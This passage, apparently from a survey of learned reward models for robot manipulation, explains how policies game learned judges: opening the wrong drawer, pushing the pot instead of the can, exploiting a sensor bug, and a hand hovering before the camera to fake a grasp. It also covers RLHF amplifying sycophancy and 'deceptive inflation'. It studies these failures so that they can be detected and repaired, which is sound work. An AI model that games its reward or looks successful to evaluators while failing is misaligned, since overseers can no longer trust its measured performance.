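Much of the improvement came from fixing one bad case, a cup-stacking task in which some cups were already stacked when the attempt began. The original Robometer predicted a progress of about 0.5 before the robot had moved anything, and training with it reduced the success rate from 45% to 5%, even though the reward also included a person's success or failure label for every attempt. In the pouring task, the original model's score rose to 0.77 in a failed attempt because the cup had moved in the right way. A person gave the same attempt 0.4.

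Training a judge on more failures did not always help. On 250 videos that people had scored, ten policy failures per task made Robometer about as accurate as five hand-guided failures did, but twenty made it less accurate than it was without adaptation. Simulated failures also helped at up to ten per task but did harm at 25 to 30. The larger sets came with longer training, so either the extra failures or the extra training could have caused the harm. Showing failures to a judge as examples in its prompt, without training it, made almost no difference.

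Wu and colleagues go further and train their judge, eVTA0, only on a policy's own attempts. It estimates the probability of eventual success from what the camera has recorded so far. The training target is the true outcome for the last frame and the next frame's estimate for every earlier one, so information about the outcome gradually spreads back to the start. If a robot often tips the bowl over after placing it at an angle, the trained judge lowers its estimate as soon as the bowl is at an angle.

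The reward is the probability of success minus 1, so the robot receives a small penalty at each step until success is certain. If the reward were the probability itself, a policy could collect more reward by prolonging the attempt, much as the Lego arm did by holding its brick.

Because the judge needs no expert demonstrations, it can be updated as the policy changes. On real manipulation tasks, these updates raised success rates by 20 to 26 percentage points over the starting policy. A fixed judge trained on the same total data did 8 to 12 points worse than the updated one. The method resembles VICE, which kept correcting its classifier with the policy's latest images, but here every attempt has a true label. Those labels still have to come from a person or from a sensor that can't be fooled.

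Engineers would also like to know which judge to trust before spending days training a robot with it. Lee and colleagues found a strong correlation in simulation (0.83) between a judge's accuracy on recorded attempts and the success of the policy it trained. On the real arm, Thiruvenkadam and colleagues found correlations of only 0.40 and 0.24 for two measures of accuracy, and neither was statistically significant with 15 combinations of judge and task. The simulated comparison included judges at early stages of training, and large differences in quality are easier to detect. The tests on recorded videos identified the judge that ruined cup stacking but could not reliably rank the others.

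## Can a policy learn the wrong task while its success rate rises?

Engineers who train a robot on a learned judge usually test the judge by checking that it scores recorded successes above recorded failures and that the robot's success rate rises during training. *CriticHack*, published in October 2026, reports experiments in which the judge passed both checks while the robot learned to open the wrong drawer more often.

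### Told to open the middle drawer

A simulated arm was instructed to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The team counted an attempt as a success if the middle drawer ended at least 54 mm open. They counted it as a wrong-object failure if the arm missed that mark but pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out.

The arm ran a diffusion policy, a network that produces each short series of movements by refining random numbers in steps. After learning from demonstrations, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%.

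The team then continued with reinforcement learning, using Robometer to score each attempt. Robometer received eight frames of the attempt, and the reward was its estimated probability of success at the last frame. Comparison runs used either RoboReward 8B or a ground-truth reward, which was the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer had opened. Each run took 5,040 attempts. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

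| Reward | Training runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 ± 3.4 | +10.9 ± 3.6 |
| RoboReward 8B | 3 | +5.9 ± 4.7 | +11.6 ± 3.8 |
| Ground truth | 5 | +13.9 ± 4.4 | +1.6 ± 3.6 |

Wrong-object failures increased in every Robometer run. The gap between Robometer and the ground-truth reward was 9.2 ± 3.8 points. Both used the same starting policy and training method, so the reward must have caused the gap.

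The effect was smaller with another starting policy and cabinet layout, where Robometer training raised the success rate by 8.4 percentage points and the wrong-object failure rate by 3.8 ± 3.0 points. Over five runs in this setup, 302 test attempts that had failed in some other way before training became successes, and 189 became wrong-object failures.

The team also ran the policies on a real Franka Research 3 arm, without further training. They tested the starting policy and three trained policies per reward, with 120 trials in each row of the table.

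| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 13 (10.8%) | 10 (8.3%) |
| Trained on Robometer | 21 (17.5%) | 29 (24.2%) |
| Trained on ground truth | 24 (20.0%) | 12 (10.0%) |

The two rewards differ by 14.2 points in wrong-object failures (95% interval 4.2 to 25.0), so the direction of the difference is fairly certain, but its size is not. The rise in success under Robometer, 6.7 ± 9.2 points, could be due to chance with this many trials.

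All of these policies could do only one task, so the results may not carry over to VLA models. One experiment with a VLA model had a better outcome. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) used its judge's scores to steer π0, an early Physical Intelligence model, by learning which random numbers to start its movements from. Success on a real arm rose from 20% to 85%, and the paper reports that the robot learned to avoid moving the wrong object, as π0 had done before. With RoboReward as the judge, success reached only 55%, which the paper attributes to RoboReward giving full marks to unrelated actions such as picking up the wrong object. Each figure comes from 20 trials, too few to detect a moderate rise in wrong-object failures.

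### Why both outcomes grow

The explanation in *CriticHack* applies the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty to whole attempts. That policy multiplies the starting probability of each attempt by exp(r/β), where r is the attempt's reward and β the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Let p₀(c) be the share of the starting policy's attempts that end in outcome c, such as opening the wrong drawer. After training, the share becomes

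p(c) = p₀(c) · E[exp(r/β) | c] / E[exp(r/β)],

where both averages run over the starting policy's attempts, the upper one only over those with outcome c. If β is large, training is weak and exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. The formula then simplifies to

p(c) ≈ p₀(c) · [1 + (r̄_c − r̄)/β],

where r̄_c is the mean score of outcome c and r̄ the mean score of all attempts. Under weak optimisation, an outcome therefore becomes more common exactly when its mean score is above the overall average. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved the same condition for language models that learn to agree with a user's false beliefs.

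On the drawer task, Robometer gave successes an average of 0.64, wrong-object failures 0.61 and all attempts 0.32. It follows that the remaining failures averaged about 0.18. With β = 2, the approximation gives these shares:

| Outcome | Share before | Mean score | Above or below average | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | +0.32 | 20.0% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 0.61 | +0.29 | 16.1% |
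| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | −0.14 | 63.9% |

Robometer scored successes only 0.03 higher than wrong-object failures. It scored wrong-object failures 0.43 higher than the other failures, most of which made little progress. Turning an attempt that made little progress into one that opens the upper drawer therefore raised the reward almost as much as turning it into a success.

To test the formula, the team reweighted the starting policy's attempts until their mean score had risen by as much as it did in training. This predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2. Across eight Robometer runs, the average increases were 10.0 and 10.2 points. Reweighting can only change the proportions of behaviours the starting policy already shows, while training can also create new ones. For one of the alternative rewards, the formula predicted a 27.7-point gain in success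 but the policies gained 15.5, so it predicts the direction of a change better than its size.

### What the accuracy score hides

A standard measure of a judge's accuracy is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counted as half. A perfect judge has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

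On the starting policy's 512 attempts, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850, which looks respectable. But only 72 of the 424 failures involved the wrong drawer. The overall figure is a weighted average of the AUROC against each kind of failure:

AUROC = λ · AUROC(wrong-object) + (1 − λ) · AUROC(other),

where λ = 72/424 ≈ 0.17 is the share of failures that involved the wrong drawer. With the measured values,

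0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 ≈ 0.850.

Robometer was barely better than chance at ranking the right drawer above the wrong one, but that comparison made up only 17% of the weight in the overall AUROC. If Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, the overall AUROC would still have been 0.76.

The team traced the weakness by changing the instruction and rescoring the same videos. With "pick up the cup", the average scores fell below 0.02, so Robometer was using the instruction. With "open the top drawer", attempts that had opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, while the wrong-object failures, which had opened the top drawer and so matched the new instruction, averaged only 0.60. Robometer's scores reflected whether a drawer had been opened, but not whether it was the one named in the instruction. RoboReward 8B made the same error.

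*TrustRoboReward* (2026), which introduces a competing judge, gives an example from another task. The instruction was to put an onion in a pot, but the robot left the onion on the table and placed an egg on the pot. The attempt deserved 1 out of 5, but four other judges, including both sizes of RoboReward, scored it 4 or 5.

Robometer's training already included videos paired with the wrong instruction, but its developers drew these pairs from the whole dataset, so a model could probably reject most of them without distinguishing between similar objects. *CriticHack* recommends adding harder examples, in which a robot performs the right action on the wrong object in the same scene.

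### When true performance falls

In the better-known form of reward over-optimisation, the true result improves for a while and then gets worse as the proxy reward continues to rise. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Because human ratings are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the true result. They trained smaller reward models to predict which of two answers the large model would score higher, then trained language models to maximise the smaller models' scores.

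If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the true score under reinforcement learning followed

R(d) = d · (a − b · log d),

where a and b depend on the reward model. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = exp(a/b − 1). The whole gain has disappeared once d is e ≈ 2.7 times as large, which corresponds to about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak.

A KL penalty did not raise the peak true score. The true score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

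A reward model trained on more data can withstand more optimisation, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of human comparisons behind the reward model and K the KL divergence that training may use. Under this law, doubling the useful K means squaring the number of comparisons, for example from a thousand to a million. Their experiments also used language models, with a large reward model in place of people.

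Robots show the same decline when optimisation is strong. When β is small, exp(r/β) rises so steeply with r that only the highest-scoring attempts matter. In one part of *CriticHack*, the diffusion policy stayed fixed and training only chose which of 24 sets of random numbers it started from. Over two drawer runs with one training algorithm, successes fell from 22 to 8 out of 128 attempts, while wrong-object failures rose from 22 to 107. This part used the second starting policy, for which Robometer gave wrong-object failures a higher average score (0.70) than successes (0.63).

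In the nut-and-peg task that Gumbsch and colleagues studied, true success stayed at zero throughout, so there was no early improvement to lose. *SOLE-R1* (2026), another study of learned judges, found that when training with general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini as judges failed, it was usually because the judge reported a high success rate while the true rate was low.

Measuring true success can catch all of these cases, because the success rate falls or never rises. But on the drawer task with full training, the success rate kept rising even as wrong-object failures became more common. That increase had already begun by the first test during training, so stopping early would have reduced the problem without eliminating it.

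### Small average errors

Reward models normally learn by minimising their average error on recorded examples. A 2025 theorem by Fluri, Lang and colleagues, in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, shows that low average error does not guarantee a good policy. *CriticHack* summarises the theorem as showing that low prediction error need not mean low regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best policy's performance.

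Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) show why with a simple case in *How to post-train on a surrogate*. Suppose one attempt in a thousand is harmful. Its true reward is −1, but the judge gives it +1 and correctly gives every other attempt 0. The judge's mean squared error is only 0.001 × 2² = 0.004. Training raises the share of harmful attempts to about 0.3% with β = 1, but to 96% with β = 0.1.

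They also prove a bound that separates the two causes of such a loss. In the notation used here,

regret ≤ C · V / (2β),

where V is the variance of the judge's error over a set of labelled attempts. The factor C measures how poorly those attempts cover what training might produce. It is the largest ratio between how often an attempt occurs under any policy on a path from the trained policy to the ideal one, and how often it occurs in the labelled set. If the labels come from the starting policy, C in this example is nearly 1,000, because training makes the harmful attempts almost a thousand times more common. A low V then promises very little.

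The drawer error was easier to find because the starting policy opened the wrong drawer in one attempt out of seven. Anyone who looked at those attempts separately could have seen how well they scored.

### A check before training

*CriticHack* turns the growth condition into a test of a judge that requires no training:

1. Run the starting policy on the test scenes.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
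3. Score every attempt with the judge.
4. Compare the mean score of the wrong-object failures with that of the attempts they could replace. If it is higher, expect training to make them more common.

On the drawer task, a wrong-object failure could replace any other attempt, so it is compared with the average of all attempts. In other tasks, the policy has fewer alternatives. For example, if a robot always picks up one of two cubes, its main alternative to stacking the wrong cube is stacking the right one.

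The team's checks used 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. A simulator can label the attempts automatically, and on a real robot a person can label them by watching the videos. In the starting policy's 120 trials with the Franka arm, Robometer gave wrong-object failures an average score of 0.59, compared with 0.10 across all trials, so the check would have revealed the problem on real images too.

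The check was correct in all nine studies where the team trained the full policy, and in seven of them the team had made the prediction beforehand. Four of those seven predictions were for a stacking task, where the arm had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube lay nearby. The table below gives the three predictions for Robometer's ordinary scores, and the fourth was for a repaired version of the reward. The starting policy chose a cube mainly by its position, and Robometer scored stacks higher when the cube came from the second position than from the first, whichever cube the arm used.

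| Position of the red cube | Decoy | Prediction for decoy stacks | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Near-red | Increase | 20% | 69% |
| Second | Near-red | No increase | 18% | 0% |
| First | Near-red in some episodes, blue in others | No increase | 18% | 0% |

In the last row, Robometer could easily distinguish the blue decoy from the red cube. The policy made the same choice of position for both decoys, so the low scores for blue stacks also steered it away from near-red stacks.

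Success reached 84% to 88% in the two arrangements without an increase. In the second row, though, the robot may have learned little about colour. The red cube happened to lie where Robometer's scores were higher. When the team swapped the two cubes, training on the same reward taught the arm to stack the decoy.

A judge's AUROC between successes and wrong-object failures predicts the change in wrong-object failures less well than comparing those failures' mean score with the average does. Across the drawer runs in which training only chose among the 24 sets of random numbers, the change in wrong-object failures had a correlation of 0.80 with how far their mean score was above the average, but only 0.10 with the AUROC.

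The procedure requires someone to name the failure in advance, since a label for the wrong drawer doesn't show whether the handle was damaged. The starting policy must also make the mistake often enough. If a mistake occurs once in a thousand attempts, there is about a 60% chance that a sample of 512 attempts will contain no examples of it. Dandapanthula and colleagues propose labelling examples closer to what a policy trained on the judge would produce, which reduced reward hacking in tests on clinical notes and a controlled sycophancy task. For a robot, this would usually require first training a policy on the suspect reward, at least in simulation.

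Shapira and colleagues also point out that, under strong optimisation, a few attempts with extremely high scores can make an outcome more common even if its mean score is below average. Passing the check therefore rules out such an increase only while training stays close to the starting policy.

### Putting the other drawers back

If the check detects a problem, the reward has to change. The team tried subtracting Robometer's score for "open the top drawer" from its score for the real instruction, but wrong-object failures then scored higher than most successes.

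The successful repair removes the evidence that earned the undeserved score. After each simulated attempt, the software copies the recorded state of the scene and moves every object not named in the instruction back to its starting position. It then renders the eight frames again and gives them to the same judge. If the arm opened only the upper drawer, the new frames show that drawer back in its starting position and the middle one still shut.

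This repair reduced the mean score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27. Successes still averaged 0.61. Across three training runs, the repaired reward raised success by 14.1 ± 4.1 points and changed wrong-object failures by 1.9 ± 3.7 points, about the same as the ground-truth reward. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had failed, decoy stacks fell from 20% to zero and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the Franka arm, policies trained with the repaired reward opened the wrong drawer in 13 of 120 trials, compared with 29 for the Robometer policies, at about the same success rate.

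Rendering the scene again without moving anything back did not help. Training with a simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved by more than 1 mm, reduced successes from 88 to 25 out of 512. In 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes, the arm had also nudged another drawer by more than 1 mm, so the rule withheld reward from nearly every success.

The repair needs no success labels, but it needs a simulator that stores every object's position and can redraw the scene with some objects moved. An engineer with such a simulator can often compute the ground-truth reward directly, as the team did for both tasks. Re-rendering is most useful where success is hard to write as a formula but easy to see in an image. Re-rendering would hide real progress if the robot had to move an unnamed object, such as a box blocking the drawer.

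A robot that practises on a real cabinet has no stored scene to edit. The team also tested a success detector for the drawer task that needs only camera images to judge an attempt. They trained it on 384 attempts labelled by the simulator. Used alone as the reward, it raised success by 15.8 ± 3.6 points without increasing wrong-object failures, and multiplying its output by Robometer's score did not improve the result further. On a real robot, a person would have to label the training attempts for each new task.

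## Do demonstrations keep a policy from gaming its reward?

A policy trained only to imitate demonstrations has no reward to game. It copies what a person did, usually while steering the robot by remote control, instead of learning from a success detector's scores of its own behavior. Most systems that learn from demonstrations go on to reinforcement learning, however, and their protection against reward gaming then depends on how strongly the demonstrations still shape the policy.

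### Copying without a reward

Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation, looks for the policy π that maximises

Σ log π(a | s),

where the sum runs over every recorded situation s and the action a that the demonstrator took in it. The recordings stay the same throughout training. A policy can raise the sum only by giving the recorded actions more probability, so flipping a brick or blocking a camera gains nothing.

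But a policy that only imitates can at best match its demonstrators, and it may do much worse. In *SimpleVLA-RL*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2025) trained a VLA model on one demonstration of each LIBERO task, and it succeeded in 48.9% of attempts. Reinforcement learning on the simulator's success signal raised this to 96.9%, while imitating 50 demonstrations per task reached 91.0%.

An imitating policy can also learn the wrong cue. If the demonstrator always picks up the cube on the left, and that cube is always red, the recordings fit "take the left cube" as well as "take the red cube". *Harness VLA* (2026) found this kind of error in a fine-tuned VLA model, which repeated the old behaviour when the instruction named a new target but the scene looked much the same. The model came from a reinforcement learning toolkit, so imitation may not be the only cause.

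In a cleaner comparison, Li and colleagues trained a model on nine tasks from a LIBERO group and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for nine different held-out tasks. Further imitation, which has no reward to exploit, raised success on the training tasks above 90% but improved only one of the held-out tasks, and success on several others fell to zero. Reinforcement learning did as well on the training tasks and generalised better, improving success on all nine held-out tasks.

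### Five ways to combine them

Methods that combine demonstrations with reinforcement learning differ in how firmly they keep the policy close to the demonstrated behaviour during training.

| Method | Role of the demonstrations | What holds the policy near them later |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating start | Set the initial policy | Nothing |
| Added imitation loss | Supply actions that training keeps making more probable | The weight of the loss, which may fade |
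| KL penalty | Train the reference policy | The size of β |
| Replay buffer | Supply part of the data in each training batch | Nothing directly |
| Advantage conditioning | Supply examples to copy, each with a quality label | The policy copies only recorded actions |

Training a robot on demonstrations first can reduce the need for shaping rewards, because a robot that already succeeds sometimes can learn from a reward for success alone. Li and colleagues tested this on five two-armed tasks. A model given no demonstrations of the tasks never succeeded, before or after reinforcement learning. With 100 demonstrations per task, reinforcement learning raised the average success rate from 7.3% to 25.4%, and with 1,000 it raised the rate from 28.2% to 50.4%.

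But training a policy on demonstrations first doesn't stop it from learning to exploit its reward later. The drawer policy in *CriticHack* also started from demonstrations, and its wrong-object failures increased as training on a learned judge moved it further from that starting point.

### A simulated hand with 25 demonstrations

In *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues (2017) first trained a policy to imitate demonstrations, then used reinforcement learning with an added imitation loss. Their simulated five-fingered hand had to move a ball, reorient a pen, open a latched door and hammer in a nail. They collected 25 successful demonstrations of each task. People gave these in virtual reality, except for the pen task, where the demonstrations came from a policy that had already learned it.

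Imitation alone usually failed. The hand could often pick up the hammer but seldom swung it near the nail. During reinforcement learning, the team therefore kept adding a push towards the demonstrated actions, with a weight in training round k of

w = 0.1 · 0.95ᵏ · A_max,

where A_max is the largest advantage among the policy's own recent actions. If A_max stays constant, the weight after 50 rounds is about 8% of what it was at the start. The team let it fade so that the demonstrations would not hold back a policy that had caught up with them. By then, however, the loss would also do little to resist an exploit.

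For comparison, the team trained the hand with shaping rewards and no demonstrations. It learned the tasks but moved strangely. It held the hammer awkwardly, used its wrist to undo the latch, and picked up an object with its fingers in what the paper calls a "socially unacceptable" position. With demonstrations and a reward only for success, its movements looked human. The policy for moving the ball also worked better when the team changed the ball's size and mass, and it reached 90% success after the equivalent of 5.8 hours of robot time instead of 98.

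The strange grips resemble the cabinet door pulled open by its edge. The policy drove the nail in, which the reward correctly counted as success, but the reward didn't specify how a hand should hold a hammer. The demonstrations supplied that requirement, so nobody had to write a formula for it.

The evidence for this is limited. The team judged from video how natural the movements looked and offered no measurement. Because the demonstrations replaced the shaping rewards, some of the improvement may have come from removing those rewards, which can themselves produce odd behaviour. All the tests took place in simulation.

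### How π*0.6 learns from its own attempts

Physical Intelligence's π*0.6, released in November 2025, uses advantage conditioning on real robots. The company calls the training method RECAP. After pretraining on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many kinds of robot, the model learns a particular task from further demonstrations and then practises it:

1. The robot makes a batch of attempts, with success labels and occasional corrections from people.
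2. A value network learns to predict, from the camera images and the instruction, how many steps remain until success. The reward behind this prediction is −1 for each step, 0 for a successful final step and a large penalty for a failed one.
3. The training software uses the predictions to estimate the advantage of each recorded action, and marks the action positive if the advantage exceeds a threshold set for the task. It marks every human correction positive.
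4. The VLA model trains to reproduce the recorded actions, good and bad, with the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" added to its input.
5. When the robot works, the software always supplies the positive label.

The advantage of a stretch of N steps is

A = −N + V(after) − V(before),

where V is minus the predicted number of remaining steps. If 50 steps pass and the prediction falls from 400 steps to 320, the advantage is −50 − 320 + 400 = 30, so the robot gained 30 steps on what the network expected.

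An accurate value network lets the training software trace a failure back to its cause. Amin and colleagues give the example of a robot that picks up a portafilter (the handled basket that holds ground coffee) at the wrong angle and later can't insert it into the espresso machine. The network lowers its value estimate at the bad grasp, so the software marks both the grasp and the failed insertion as negative.

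The robot had 200 seconds to make a double espresso without a serious mistake such as a spill, and 600 seconds to fold, label and stack a cardboard box. The final model succeeded more than 90% of the time on every task except folding varied laundry, where the tests used button-up shirts. It also made espresso for 13 hours without stopping and assembled boxes that a factory used to package chocolates.

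In one experiment, Amin and colleagues corrected a faulty definition of success. Their starting policy often folded a T-shirt with the collar facing down. They adopted a stricter rule that counted a fold as successful only if the collar was centred and facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, with no human corrections or new demonstrations, the robot met the rule 97% of the time. The fault was easy to remove because people knew about it and could see it in the finished shirt.

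### Does copying labelled actions leave less room for exploits?

There is a good argument that it does. Training by this method never asks the policy to search for whatever action the value network rates highest. It copies actions that a person or an earlier policy has already taken. If π(a) is the share of action a in the recorded data for some situation, and P(+) the share of all actions there with a positive label, Bayes' rule gives the new policy as

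π(a | +) = π(a) · P(+ | a) / P(+).

Since P(+ | a) can't exceed 1, a round of training multiplies the probability of any action by at most 1/P(+).

The starting policy flips the brick once in a hundred tries. If the value network wrongly favours the flip, so that every flip is labelled positive, and 30% of all recorded actions are labelled positive, the share of flips rises to 1%/0.3 ≈ 3.3%. In the earlier example, maximising the same reward under a weak KL penalty raised it to 99.6%. Labelling actions only positive or negative also discards the size of the error, so a flip that the network greatly overrates gains no more than one that barely passes the threshold.

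However, the limit applies to a single round. If every round used only the newest policy's attempts and the share of positive labels stayed at 30%, flips would reach 11% after two rounds and 37% after three. RECAP slows this down by keeping all earlier data, including the demonstrations, and by restarting each round from the pretrained model, which the team found useful for avoiding drift. An optional setting has the opposite effect because it exaggerates the difference between the policy with the positive label and the policy without one. Amin and colleagues warn that a high value can produce aggressive movements.

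The limit also doesn't help much with a mistake that is already common. The imitating policy in *CriticHack* opened the wrong drawer in 14% of attempts. If a judge marked all of those attempts positive, and 30% of attempts were positive overall, the policy could open the wrong drawer in 47% of attempts after one round.

So far, this argument rests on the mathematics of the method, and the published results don't test it. Amin and colleagues used the same laundry data to compare RECAP with PPO and with advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which copies recorded actions but gives the better ones more weight. RECAP folded considerably more laundry per hour than either. This shows that it learns well from a reward based on people's labels, but doesn't show that it resists a faulty reward. The reported success rates also come from human raters, so a defect that raters consistently overlooked would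 raise both the reward and the measured success. A direct test would give each training method the same deliberately flawed reward and measure the outcomes independently of that reward.

Several systems built on this recipe in 2026, and their changes affect where an error could enter:

- *GigaBrain-0.5M* (2026) has a world model predict both the value and future states, and gives these predictions to the policy. A false prediction could therefore influence the robot's actions directly.
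- Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a single general model trained partly on data from RECAP, with labels for the speed and quality of each attempt. It matched the separately trained specialists on laundry, espresso and boxes.
- *WCM* (2026) runs RECAP and AWR with a new value network on a real WidowX arm. The team chose methods that reuse recorded data partly because fresh attempts can damage the robot.
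- *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026) trains its value network on successes and failures but its policy only on successes. An attempt that someone wrongly labelled a success would still be among the examples to copy.

### A sensor that stayed on without contact

The wall-sensor exploit shows what can happen when demonstrations guide exploration but nothing keeps the policy close to them. In *Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems*, Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2019) trained an agent called R2D3 to control a simulated character with a first-person view. In one task, the character had to hold a door open by keeping a block against a sensor on the wall, then walk through and collect an apple, which earned the reward. The intended method was to stack two blocks so that one rested against the sensor.

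Three people recorded a total of 100 demonstrations in which they stacked the blocks as intended. The agent instead found a bug in the simulation that let a precise press keep the sensor active after contact had ended, so it could earn the reward without stacking the blocks.

R2D3 stores human demonstrations in a replay buffer, a collection of past experience used for training. Each training example comes from the demonstrations with a fixed probability ρ, and otherwise from the agent's own attempts. The agent uses both to estimate how much reward each action will lead to, and favours the actions with the highest estimates. Its objective does not penalise departures from the demonstrations. The best values of ρ were also small, so most of the data came from the agent itself.

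The demonstrations may even have made the exploit easier to find. The same agent without demonstrations earned no reward on any of the eight tasks, and behaviour cloning didn't learn any of them. On two other tasks, Gulcehre and colleagues saw that the demonstrations led the agent to spend its time near the important objects long before it could complete the tasks. An agent that often carries blocks to the sensor has many more chances to press one against it in an unusual way than an agent that wanders around the room.

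### Pushing where people grasped

Li and colleagues report a departure from demonstrations that is harder to judge. In the RoboTwin task Move Can Pot, a robot has to move a can to a place beside a pot. In every demonstration, the robot grasped the can, carried it over and put it down. After reinforcement learning, the VLA model pushed the can into place instead. It also learned to push objects in a task that required putting one beside another. Li and colleagues call the behaviour "pushcut", short for "push-driven shortcut".

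Their training set-up encouraged such discoveries. A successful attempt earned 1 and any other earned 0, no matter how the robot had moved the can. The team made the model's actions more random during practice and removed the KL penalty, partly because it might limit exploration. The success rate on Move Can Pot rose from 28.1% to 61.2%. Li and colleagues illustrate pushcut with pictures but don't count how many of the successes involved it.

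They regard pushing as a more efficient solution, and it is legitimate by their description of the task. The can ends up beside the pot, as they wanted, so the reward should count it. Pushing would be a failure if the can were open and full, if it could scratch the table, or if the instruction had asked the robot to lift it, but it would earn the same reward in each case.

The can leaves the table in every demonstration, but we can't tell from this whether the people who designed the demonstrations cared about lifting it or simply found grasping convenient. A strong KL penalty would preserve the grasp either way, even when pushing is better.

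*Prism-GRPO* (2026), a later study of the same task, reports a shortcut that is much harder to defend: some policies pushed the pot towards the can and left the can where it was. The simulator evidently accepted at least some of these attempts, presumably because its test depends on the objects' relative positions. The arm that slid the table under its block exploited a similar gap. *Prism-GRPO* calls the behaviour a "shove-cheat" and describes the instruction as requiring the robot to lift and place the can, which would rule out pushcut as well.

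The shortcut also carried over to a real robot. The team took policies from three training methods, each with a simulated success rate of about 65%, and ran 25 trials per policy. The robot placed the can properly in 6, 4 and 2 of the 25 trials, and it again went for the pot instead of the can. The team had chosen the versions that did this most often in simulation, so the trials can't show how common the behaviour normally is.

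## Does human feedback correct the reward?

A person watching the robot push the pot towards the can would probably have called the attempt a failure, even though the simulator counted it as a success. Human feedback can bring such judgements into the reward. Since people can't score every attempt, engineers usually train a reward model on a limited number of human judgements. The policy can then exploit errors in both the model and the judgements.

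### From choices to scores

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, asked people to compare behaviours because they found that people compare more consistently than they score. A person watches two clips of a simulated robot, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one, which takes three to five seconds. The reward model scores every moment of both clips. If the totals are R_A and R_B, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability that the person prefers clip A:

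P(A) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(R_B − R_A)).

Training adjusts the reward model to assign the highest possible probability to the choices people made. The penalty for each choice is −log of the probability the model assigned to it.

Suppose clip A shows an arm lifting a block and totals 1.2, while clip B shows the arm nudging it and totals 0.2. The formula gives a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73 that the person picks A. If the person picks A, the penalty is 0.31, and training raises A's total and lowers B's in proportion to 1 − 0.73 = 0.27. If the person picks B, the penalty is 1.31, and the totals move 2.7 times as far in the opposite direction. Surprising answers therefore change the model most, including those given by mistake. To limit the effect of these mistakes, Christiano and colleagues assume that people answer at random 10% of the time.

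The policy trains against the current reward model while people compare clips of the policy's recent behaviour, and the reward model trains on their answers. With 700 comparisons per task, simulated robots that walked, swam or reached for a point did nearly as well as robots trained on the benchmark's own reward. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which people made in less than an hour. OpenAI's post about the same project, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), reports that the team spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand and got a less elegant flip.

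### The hand in front of the camera

The post also describes the failure the project is best known for in robotics. A simulated hand had to grasp an object while people judged it from video. A flat image contains little information about depth, so a hand between the camera and the object can appear to be holding it. The policy learned to put the hand there. People approved of the apparent grasp, the reward model learned to score it highly, and training made it more common. The case comes from the post, not from the research paper that Krakovna and colleagues credit. The post illustrates it with an animation and gives no numbers.

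OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. Collecting more answers from the original view would not have helped, because the answers were wrong and the reward model had learned them accurately.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse this situation mathematically. A person sees only an observation o of what happened, and forms a belief about the events behind it. The person's choices then depend on

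G_obs = E[G | o],

where G is the true return and the average runs over everything the person thinks may have happened. If each event always produces the same observation, unlimited comparisons teach the reward model G_obs instead of G, and training favours whichever policy looks best.

Suppose a real grasp by the hand is worth 1 and hovering is worth 0, but both produce the same picture, which people think is 80% likely to show a grasp. Each then earns a reward of 0.8. If the hand's attempts to grasp succeed 30% of the time and the failures are obvious, trying to grasp earns 0.24 on average, while hovering earns 0.8. Hovering would still earn more if 99% of attempts succeeded. Once the white lines make the two pictures different, hovering earns nothing.

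Lang and colleagues prove that if the policy that looks best to people is not optimal, it must have at least one of two faults compared with an optimal policy. In "deceptive inflation", people overestimate its results more than they do the optimal policy's. In "overjustification", it sacrifices real performance and people underestimate it less. Neither fault requires intent. An arm that stopped after every grasp to hold the object up to the camera could be overjustifying, if the delay mattered more than the evidence that the grasp had succeeded.

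Reward learning can account for people's limited view if researchers know what those people see and how they interpret it. In four small tests with simulated people, this approach found the best policy three times, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. The ordinary method never found it. But when two outcomes always look the same, no number of comparisons can reveal their separate values.

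In manipulation, force is often hard to judge by sight. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalties for large motor torques from their benchmark rewards because a person watching the robot can't see torque. Similarly, someone comparing videos of two grasps may be unable to tell which one is crushing the object.

### Drawing a curve of progress

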